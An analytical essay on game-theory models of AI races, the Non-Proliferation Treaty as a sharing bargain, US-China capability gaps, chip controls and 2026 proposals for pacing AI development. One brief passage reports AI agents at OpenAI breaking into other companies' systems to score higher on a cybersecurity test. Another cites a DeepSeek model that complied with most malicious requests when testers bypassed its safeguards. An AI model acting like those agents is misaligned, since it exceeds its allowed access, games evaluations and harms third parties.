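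Stafford and Trager expect large-scale cheating to be hard to hide, because a laggard would have to hire people and acquire equipment. They also suggest that the chance to cheat a little could help a deal by attracting laggards that would otherwise refuse. This argument holds only if small-scale research is unlikely to succeed. If a few people could make the discovery that lets a laggard catch up, the leader would have to worry about small violations too.

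In the second extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries. It can't insist on one old discovery for each new one, so the leader promises to hand over one discovery every K periods, and the deal ends if the leader misses a date. In the worked example, a schedule of one every three periods would roughly match the leader's rate of progress, but the leader would have a 22 percent chance of discovering nothing in any three periods. A run of bad luck could close the gap completely and leave the leader with nothing to hand over. The laggard couldn't tell this from cheating, so a race could start even if the leader had been honest.

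Stafford and Trager still find that the schedule can be an equilibrium, but only if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, the income from them is neither too low nor too high, and few of them can lead to the breakthrough. Outside the formal model, they add that a leader can probably hide a discovery only by not selling products based on it. A leader that secretly moves closer to the breakthrough also does little harm to a laggard that has already given up on winning.

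### The lag between building a system and releasing it

A firm can use a new AI system internally for months before telling anyone. In one extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's progress becomes visible only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag L. If two firms have agreed to pace at the safety speed g, one can secretly race at speed 1 for the whole lag. Its rival then finds out and races too, but the firm that broke the agreement keeps a lead of (1 − g)L.

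With short lags, the lead gained by cheating isn't worth the added danger. The gain from cheating grows with the lag L, and above a limit L*, pacing can't be sustained. Fudenberg and Koh define L* as the lag at which a secret race is worth exactly as much as pacing. The next table applies their formula to the profits, safety speed and discount rate of the earlier pacing example, with a constant hazard once the frontier passes the safety threshold.

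| Hazard beyond the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds | Lead gained by cheating for that long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 or more | No limit | – |

The lags are in the model's abstract units of time and can't be read as months. The important result is how quickly the limit rises as the hazard increases. Below the lower hazard cutoff, no amount of openness helps. Just above it, firms have to see each other's progress almost immediately. Above the upper cutoff, a firm would rather keep pace with safety even if its rival could never catch it cheating. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

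Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by giving inside access to an independent evaluator such as the non-profit METR. In this extension, though, a system creates risk only once the firm deploys it. If systems can do damage inside the laboratory before then, secret racing endangers the cheater sooner, which should discourage it somewhat. But a disaster could also come before anyone outside knew the agreement had failed.

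### When news of a stop arrives late

*Racing to Ruin* also covers the case in which a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped for good. Until the rival finds out, the firm that stopped is in the worst position. Its technology stops improving, its rival takes its customers, and the risk of disaster continues because the rival is still advancing.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the size of these effects in one example. The hazard rate is 1 while either firm advances, so if neither stops, disaster comes after one unit of time on average. The discount rate is 0.1. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 while it advances and shrinks at a rate of 0.25 while its rival advances. As a multiple of its current profit rate, a firm's payoff is 10 if both firms stop now, 1.18 if both race until disaster, and 0.74 if it stops alone and its rival never notices.

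If the news takes less than 15 units of time on average, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. If it takes longer, there are still equilibria in which both stop, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. The threshold is very long compared with the one unit that disaster usually takes, because a safe stop is worth so much more than a race that a firm will accept a small chance of it.

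When news is quick, each firm is instead tempted to stop second, because the one that holds out keeps a slightly better technology. Both may therefore continue past the point where they would have stopped if they could see each other perfectly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough news, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay, so this temptation has little effect.

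### Trust, and why faster news can hurt

All this assumes that each firm knows its rival would stop if given a good reason. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops. Their measure of trust is the probability that a firm gives to its rival being rational. Trust falls into three zones. With the numbers above and an average delay of 2.5, these are:

- Below about 8 percent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
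- From about 8 to 21 percent, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately, and another in which nobody stops.
- Above about 21 percent, rational firms can still stop immediately, and there is a limit on how often they fail to. At 50 percent trust, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 7 percent.

These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If a safe stop were worth less, firms would need more trust.

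The zones exist because firms can stop in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because the firm spends less time exposed before its rival finds out. But it makes an agreed stop harder to keep. Each firm is tempted to carry on until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting if confirmation comes quickly.

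The next table shows what happens at a trust level of 8.3 percent, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Average delay | Would both stop at an agreed time? | Would a firm stop first? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Yes | No | Both stop, or both race |
| 1 | No | No | Both always race |
| 0.5 | No | Yes | One can stop and the other follow |

As monitoring improves, early stopping therefore becomes impossible once the average delay falls below about 2.3, then possible again once it falls below about 0.56. Even at a delay of 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh's formula guarantees only that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most 90 percent.

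The harmful range depends on serious doubt about the rival, and the example sets trust very low. If trust is 50 percent, faster news never takes the firms out of the top zone. The result also depends on stops being permanent. A laboratory that can restart risks less by stopping first, and its threat to restart gives the rival another reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh expect that reversible stops could support earlier restraint, but also that threats to resume could prolong a race. So the warning about monitoring applies best to steps that are hard to undo, such as dismantling equipment.

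### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest historical test of a sharing deal is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow greatly within a decade. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 have the means to build them.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the treaty's first drafts solely to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. By the end of 1966 they had agreed to ban transfers to any state that did not already have them. Many of the states without weapons objected that this would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots. According to Stafford and Trager, the objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within ten years. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the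 text to meet the objectors' demands, and the United Nations General Assembly approved it in June 1968.

Two articles carry most of the exchange:

- Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspections must "avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties".
- Article IV gives members the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes, and commits them to help bring it about.

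The industrial states among the bargainers cared about both. West Germany, Italy and Japan worried that inspectors would learn commercial secrets and that their reactor industries would fall behind those of the nuclear powers. They signed the treaty but took years to ratify it, West Germany and Italy until 1975 and Japan until 1976. India and Brazil also pressed for better terms but then refused to sign.

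Stafford and Trager read these negotiations as an example of the middle-gap result. The nuclear powers made concessions because several states could credibly threaten to build a bomb soon. Most of the other states accepted because they weren't too close to having one and wanted help with nuclear energy. The exchange also reduced shared risks, as it does in the model. The IAEA advises countries that are new to nuclear power on how to prevent accidents and protect their fuel from theft.

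The treaty even preserves the laggard's threat, since Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice.

But the comparison is weak at one important point. In the model, the leader makes new discoveries while handing over old ones, so the laggard comes no closer to winning. In 1968 the nuclear powers already had the bomb, and what another country needed to build its first weapon was fixed, so help with reactors and fuel could only bring that country closer. Stafford and Trager treat this difference as a simplification in which the leader makes its breakthrough immediately, but it also removes the leader's new discoveries, which keep the deal stable in the model. To share safely, the nuclear powers had to separate civilian knowledge from military knowledge, or inspect well enough to catch anyone who combined them.

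In a 2014 article, Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was such a bargain. Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that gave up the bomb, and notes that it shared nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to winning over the states without weapons. They quote Swango's own remark that these states, including the superpowers' allies, would not join a discriminatory system unless they got something in return.

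Both can be right about 1968, because a government can win votes with a promise it doesn't regard as binding. But the deal enforces itself only if a member loses something by leaving, and a member loses little if outsiders get the same help. Swango's evidence on this point is hard to dismiss for the treaty's early years. In 2020 Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the main suppliers began to require membership of non-proliferation agreements only after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, and that the prospect of help then persuaded some states to join. If so, the treaty came to resemble the model's deal several years after it was signed.

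### Whether nuclear help spread the bomb

Critics of the exchange say it armed the states it was meant to restrain. The most detailed test, Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Kroenig counts only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help building plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. By Kroenig's count, twelve states received it. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such help.

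With other influences held constant, a state that had received sensitive assistance was about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year as one that had not, an increase of 711 percent. Among the 18 states that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338 percent, which suggests that the first figure is partly due to differences in which states wanted a bomb. When recipients were matched with similar states that had received no help, the increase was more than 1,200 percent.

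These estimates are rough because they rest on only nine acquisitions. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95 percent range of about 2.3 to 28 times the risk for the first figure, and about 1.1 to 17 times for states with programmes. A country's own industry mattered more than foreign help. States above a threshold of steel and electricity production were about 31 times as likely to acquire weapons as those below it.

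Kroenig's result is weaker evidence against the treaty than critics might hope. His measure leaves out research reactors, power reactors and training, which make up most of what members receive under Article IV. None of the three successful recipients got help as a reward for joining. The Soviet Union helped China, and France helped Israel, before the treaty existed, and Pakistan has never joined. The study does support limiting what leaders share, because some kinds of knowledge shorten the laggard's path too much.

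The findings of two other studies, on ordinary civilian help, are less favourable to the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that states that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire the bomb. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance, and also found that recipients were more likely to pursue weapons.

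States that are thinking about a bomb have an extra reason to ask for civilian help, so this link may partly reflect an interest in weapons that came before the help. Fuhrmann's study also found that states that joined the treaty were less likely to begin a weapons programme. That fits the idea of a bargain in which the help tempts states to seek weapons and membership restrains them. But earlier intentions may explain this finding too, because a government with no interest in the bomb gives up little by joining. Hymans (2011) doubts even that civilian help builds military capacity, and argues from the case of Tito's Yugoslavia that in developing countries it may often hold back a weapons programme.

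Egypt shows how hard it is to separate these explanations in a single case. Stafford and Trager write that civilian help seems to have persuaded Egypt and Ukraine to do without the bomb. According to Kroenig, Egypt wanted the bomb for decades and failed to get it because the Soviet Union and China refused to supply it, though Kroenig also lists Egypt as receiving French help with plutonium from 1980.

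### Whether the closest laggards stayed out

If the middle-gap reading is right, the states that refused the treaty should have been those closest to a bomb. The table compares some states that refused with capable states that joined.

| State | Position in the late 1960s | Treaty | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Could assemble a weapon by 1967 | Never joined | Yes |
| India | Had a plant for extracting plutonium | Never joined | First explosion in 1974 |
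| Pakistan | Far behind, with no weapons programme | Never joined | First weapon around 1990 |
| Brazil | Early civilian research | Joined in 1998 | None |
| Sweden | Had done research on a bomb | Ratified in 1970 | None |
| West Germany | Advanced nuclear industry | Ratified in 1975 | None |
| Japan | Advanced nuclear industry | Ratified in 1976 | None |

Israel best fits the idea that states close to a bomb would refuse to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It was so close that no offer of reactors could match what it would give up, and the treaty recognised as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a device before 1967. India also fits fairly well, but Pakistan, which stayed out because of India, was a long way from a bomb at the time. West Germany and Japan had at least as much industrial capacity as India, and Sweden had already worked on a weapon, yet all three joined.

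Distance from the bomb therefore explains only some of the choices, and military protection and local enemies seem to explain more. West Germany and Japan had American guarantees, whereas India, Pakistan and Israel each faced a hostile neighbour. Kroenig estimates that a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state was associated with about 83 percent less risk of acquiring weapons, and that a lasting rivalry was associated with about 11 times the risk. Both estimates are only weakly significant, and neither is significant among states that already had programmes.

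This is consistent with the model, because a protected state loses less by going without the weapon, and in the worked case a laggard that loses less will accept a deal at a smaller gap. The nuclear record also shows that this loss can differ greatly between laggards that are equally far behind. A leader that wants a close laggard to stop may do better to offer it protection than more technology.

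North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, admits that the system has failed to stop several countries, but still calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

Grossi also criticises Iran for boasting that it had everything needed for a bomb while denying any intention to build one. A laggard that makes its threat visible enough to sustain a deal may also give its rivals a reason to attack. Stafford and Trager's model leaves out this risk, because the leader can respond to a breach only by ending sharing and racing. Real leaders and their allies can also use force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026.

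## How large the gaps in artificial intelligence are, and what policy does to them

Most models of technology races were written with AI in mind, so the gaps between AI developers should show which model applies. But the available measurements of those gaps differ, and none is in the units used in the models.

### What the benchmarks show

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one index. According to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index on 8 December 2026 with 65 points. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 57, so OpenAI was at most 8 points behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47.

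Other measures had shown China catching up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives estimates by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives an even lower figure for October. The percentages in the last two rows of the table are calculated from the index scores.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | American lead over China |
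|---|---|---|
| May | Bloomberg Intelligence | 9% |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| October | China Daily | about 3% |
| Around the start of November | Artificial Analysis index | 12 points, or 21% |
| 8 December | Artificial Analysis index | 18 points, or 28% |

The jump from 3 to 21 percent within a few weeks is partly real, since the best American score on the index rose by 7 points in the last month or so and the best Chinese score by 1. But most of the jump must come from the tests. When two models score 97 and 94 on an easy test, the gap is 3 percent, although the second makes twice as many mistakes. On a harder test the same two models may be far apart. Artificial Analysis has also changed its index since January, when the gap was only 4 points. Questions that developers can't see in advance now count for 60 percent of the score, and complex tasks that a model carries out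 on its own count for 55 percent. Huxiu reports that the new version exposed Chinese weaknesses in scientific research and software engineering, while Chinese developers still lead in making video and in small models that run on a phone or laptop. A single gap doesn't show these differences, but nearly all the formal models of races assume that one number describes who is ahead.

A gap in months is usually the time a laggard takes to match a score the leader has already reached, so nobody can know today's gap until the laggard reaches the leader's current score. In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic puts American systems "at least several months ahead" and calls such estimates uncertain. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may grow to as much as nine months.

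The gap in computing power is much larger. According to an analysis of company plans cited by Anthropic, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures leave out Nvidia chips that Chinese firms import, smuggle or rent abroad. Another study Anthropic cites estimates that if the United States tightened its chip controls, it would have access to about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Huxiu reports an estimate that American computing power equals 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times what the Chinese company DeepSeek has. China would be much further behind than it is if ability depended on chips alone.

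### Models that nobody outside has seen

The scores above cover only models that outsiders can test. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or give it only to chosen partners, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. If the leader holds each model for six months before release and the laggard holds each for one, a four-month gap between their public releases means the laggard is actually nine months behind. If the laggard holds its models longer than the leader does, the public gap overstates the real one. Anthropic notes that Chinese developers, who used to publish their best models for anyone to download, now tend to keep them private.

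Internal models matter more when they help to build their successors. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). If a leader's progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead contains as much progress as a twelve-month lead did before. A gap that stays the same in months then doubles in discoveries, the measure used in Stafford and Trager's model.

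There is also more than one gap. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out that the United States has three leading firms and China has dozens of strong ones. The American leaders are closer to one another than the best Chinese developer is to the top, so there is a close race between firms within a less close race between countries. A policy aimed at one race can leave the other unchanged.

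### Widening the lead to buy time

Anthropic argues that democracies should lead in AI because it could let an authoritarian government repress people without human enforcers, and could change the military balance. It also argues that if American and Chinese developers are nearly level, firms in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. A large lead would give the United States time for caution and more influence in talks with China. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028 if the United States tightens chip controls and stops Chinese firms from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Chhabra's (2025) Senate testimony likewise focused on access to advanced chips.

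Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips in foreign data centres.

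The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports the policy directly, because the leader's safety rises in proportion to its gap over the nearest rival. But Anthropic's nearest rivals are American, and chip controls against China do not slow them. A national lead therefore gives the leading firm time only if American firms also agree among themselves to slow down, or their government makes them.

A lead can also be used only once. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two for safety work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. That is the entire lead Anthropic hopes for in 2028, and more than the United States seems to have now. A leader that used all of it on caution would finish level with its rival, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In *Reacting to Dario's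 "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that even two years would be enough. Lifland thinks that safety needs many years of slower development and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long".

The policy could also backfire by leading China to gamble. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a rival that is careful when the race is even can start gambling when it falls behind, if enmity is high. The policy therefore works only if controls put China so far behind that gambling no longer seems worthwhile, and if Chinese leaders believe they are that far behind. Anthropic expects a lead in chips to grow into a lasting lead in AI, which implies that China could fall that far behind. But the period when China is behind and can still hope to catch up would be dangerous, and it might last for years.

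Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers already take less care. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety tests as of 2025. A DeepSeek model from that year complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These developers may be cutting corners because they are behind and feel the pressure of a race, but the figures could equally reflect small safety teams or different rules. The evidence also concerns misuse by customers more than gambles on a decisive breakthrough.

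Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. It might attack, a possibility the formal models leave out. Karl Mueller, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), warns that a state might strike first if it feared, even mistakenly, that its rival was about to gain the means to disarm it. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals that would use a similar threat to restrain both countries, since each could sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. If such threats are credible, a lead is worth less than it appears, because the leader can't use it freely.

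A very wide lead may also remove the leader's reason to make a deal, as it does in Stafford and Trager's model when the gap exceeds the middle range. Anthropic instead expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. The two views are compatible if a leader far ahead can share fewer than one discovery for each new one it makes. However, it would have to offer that deal when it had little to fear from refusing.

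### Sharing in return for restraint

This idea has few supporters among current policymakers. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that could make peace more attractive to a rival than attacking an AI project. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would adopt standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Firms would join to keep their access to valuable markets and get government help. Both proposals differ somewhat from the deal in Stafford and Trager's model, in which the laggard gives up its own research.

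Both countries are doing the reverse. The United States has its chip rule, and on 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne (2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites and programming interfaces, and that it exempts technology that is already public.

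Controls can also make an offer to share more valuable. The leader can trade its older discoveries for restraint only if the laggard can't get them without a deal. If Chinese developers can already use distillation to copy much of what American models do, as Anthropic says they have, the United States has less to offer them. A crackdown on distillation would give it more to offer. Similarly, the promise of help seems to have drawn states into the nuclear non-proliferation bargain mainly after suppliers began to withhold that help from states outside it.

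What the leader shares also matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls let the American lead grow during an agreement, China's threat to leave becomes weaker each year, as a laggard's does in Stafford and Trager's model when it accepts regular payments. An agreement that slowed both countries enough to hold the gap steady would avoid this.

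Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests the opposite danger, that sharing would narrow the gap and leave the two sides racing from closer positions if the deal collapsed. Monitoring would also be hard. Vaynman and Volpe note that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. The sharing deal also requires the laggard to stop research, which its rival may find harder to verify than a factory closure.

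Amodei has also proposed that democracies share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, which describes the plan, objects that a failure to control AI would harm members and outsiders alike. In terms of the sharing model, the plan rewards the laggards least likely to race and gives the most determined one no reason to stop. It might still persuade some allies not to build their own frontier models, which would leave fewer places for an accident to happen.

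### Slowing down together

Leaders of the main AI firms said repeatedly in 2026 that they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis and Amodei both said so at Davos in January, where Amodei said of a pause by every competitor, "I think that would be better for the world," as Fudenberg and Koh record. The subject had become urgent by July, after AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In this case an accident did make a developer stop, though it happened at that developer's own company and the pause was temporary.

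Amodei gives this incident as one of two reasons for pacing. The other is that AI itself has sped up AI development since about the summer. Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
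3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify what the others do.

Within days of the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed it (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had already written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

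*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives this policy its best theoretical support. In its model, two firms can advance only as fast as safety does, without an outside enforcer, if they see enough danger and see each other's progress soon enough. Amodei's first step addresses the second condition, because embedded evaluators can shorten how long a firm could race in secret. His terms are a problem, however, because he promises pacing without a loss of commercial advantage or of the American lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium the follower catches up, so a follower has no reason to accept a fixed gap.

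Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition for customers and investors produces bad outcomes, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race its head wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms. A motive to protect a lead doesn't make pacing useless, but it gives followers grounds to see a proposal for restraint as an attempt to keep them behind.

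The American government has taken up only part of the idea. At the end of September, six firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), although the two countries had made progress at a summit. Amodei credits the White House with setting up an incident hotline with China.

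In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. That position is narrower than the preference voiced at Davos, which depended on every competitor joining. His new essay suggests laws that include a 60- to 90-day wait before a developer could use a much better model to improve its next ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day wait and had also delayed a training run.

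Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout, would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. Delaying a single training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they show why a pause that sounds long may set a leader back only slightly and also achieve little.

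If only American firms slowed down, and their lead is between several months and nine months, the longer waiting period could use up half of that lead or more. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, because slower progress at the frontier would then slow them too. A smaller gap would increase the danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues but could reduce it in that of Stafford and colleagues. Lifland favors a deal with China and would pause research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious. Lifland would resume research only if China proved determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allows.

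Joint pacing also requires decision-makers to believe that the danger is great and that their rivals may hold back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A leader who shares that belief will accept less delay than one who expects disaster.

### If ordinary advances already pay well

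Stafford and Trager's model implies that no gap between AI rivals, whatever its size, prevents a race if each ordinary discovery brings in enough income, at least under one-for-one sharing.

AI advances seem valuable. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that there were "literally trillions of dollars per year" to be made from AI, and that this made restraint very difficult (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Karpf cites reports that Anthropic was telling investors of a possible $30 trillion market. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater profits from progress also make restraint harder. If a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 3 instead of 2, with the rest of their pacing example unchanged, the danger needed before pacing becomes possible doubles from 0.5 to 1.

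A large market doesn't by itself show whether the model's condition holds, because the condition compares the income from a discovery with the cost of making it and the harm from accidents. According to Karpf, Anthropic had made a profit for only two quarters in a row. The laggard also has to earn enough from the discovery. In the model, both sides earn equally from a discovery that both have, and the income lasts forever, but Chinese firms may earn much less. Huxiu reports that on the Artificial Analysis tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 per task, while GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. Anthropic says investors have begun to worry about how Chinese developers will make money.

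The next table shows how much this matters to a laggard with no hope of winning. It starts from the worked case where a discovery brought in 0.9 per period and a deal held only at a gap of 2, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption about the laggard | Income per discovery above which it keeps working |
|---|---|
| As in the worked case | 0.33 |
| Its income from each discovery fades by 20 percent per period | 1.58 |
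| It earns a tenth of the income instead of half | 1.64 |
| It makes discoveries at one eleventh of the rate, for the same cost | 3.62 |

At an income of 0.9, the laggard keeps working in the first row and gives up in all the others, so a very large gap would prevent the race after all. The last row roughly represents strict chip controls, but its result assumes that the laggard makes fewer discoveries for the same cost. If a laggard with an eleventh of the chips also spends an eleventh as much and causes an eleventh as many accidents, each discovery costs it the same as before, so it will do less research but won't stop. Controls make a distant laggard quit only if they raise the cost of each discovery.

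China's developers have not quit, which is consistent with the idea that ordinary advances bring large rewards. But they may instead expect to catch up, or their government may fear defeat too much to let them stop. It would be better evidence if a laggard openly gave up on leading and still funded frontier research.

The leader's choice depends mainly on how the income from a discovery compares with the damage the laggard's research may do. Suppose Chinese research has a 5 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs the United States $300 billion, the scale of damage Amodei fears from a future swarm of agents. The expected loss is $15 billion a year. By the model's formula, a leader far ahead would break a one-for-one deal if a single ordinary discovery earned more than $30 billion a year in total. If the chance of an accident were 1 percent, the threshold would be $6 billion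 a year.

Nobody has measured that chance, or how much income a discovery adds once rivals have copied it. There are also no good estimates of how likely the next advance is to be decisive, or of how much a small lead affects who wins. Enmity, or how bad each side thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster, is just as uncertain. Anthropic ranks Chinese leadership in AI among the greatest threats to a good outcome, which suggests that it would find losing very bad, but an American company's opinion is not evidence of how the Chinese government sees an American victory. In the worked example of the gambling laggard, the effect of widening the lead depends on the Chinese government's view, because China would gamble if it thought defeat was 90 percent as bad as a disaster but wait if it thought defeat was 80 percent as bad.
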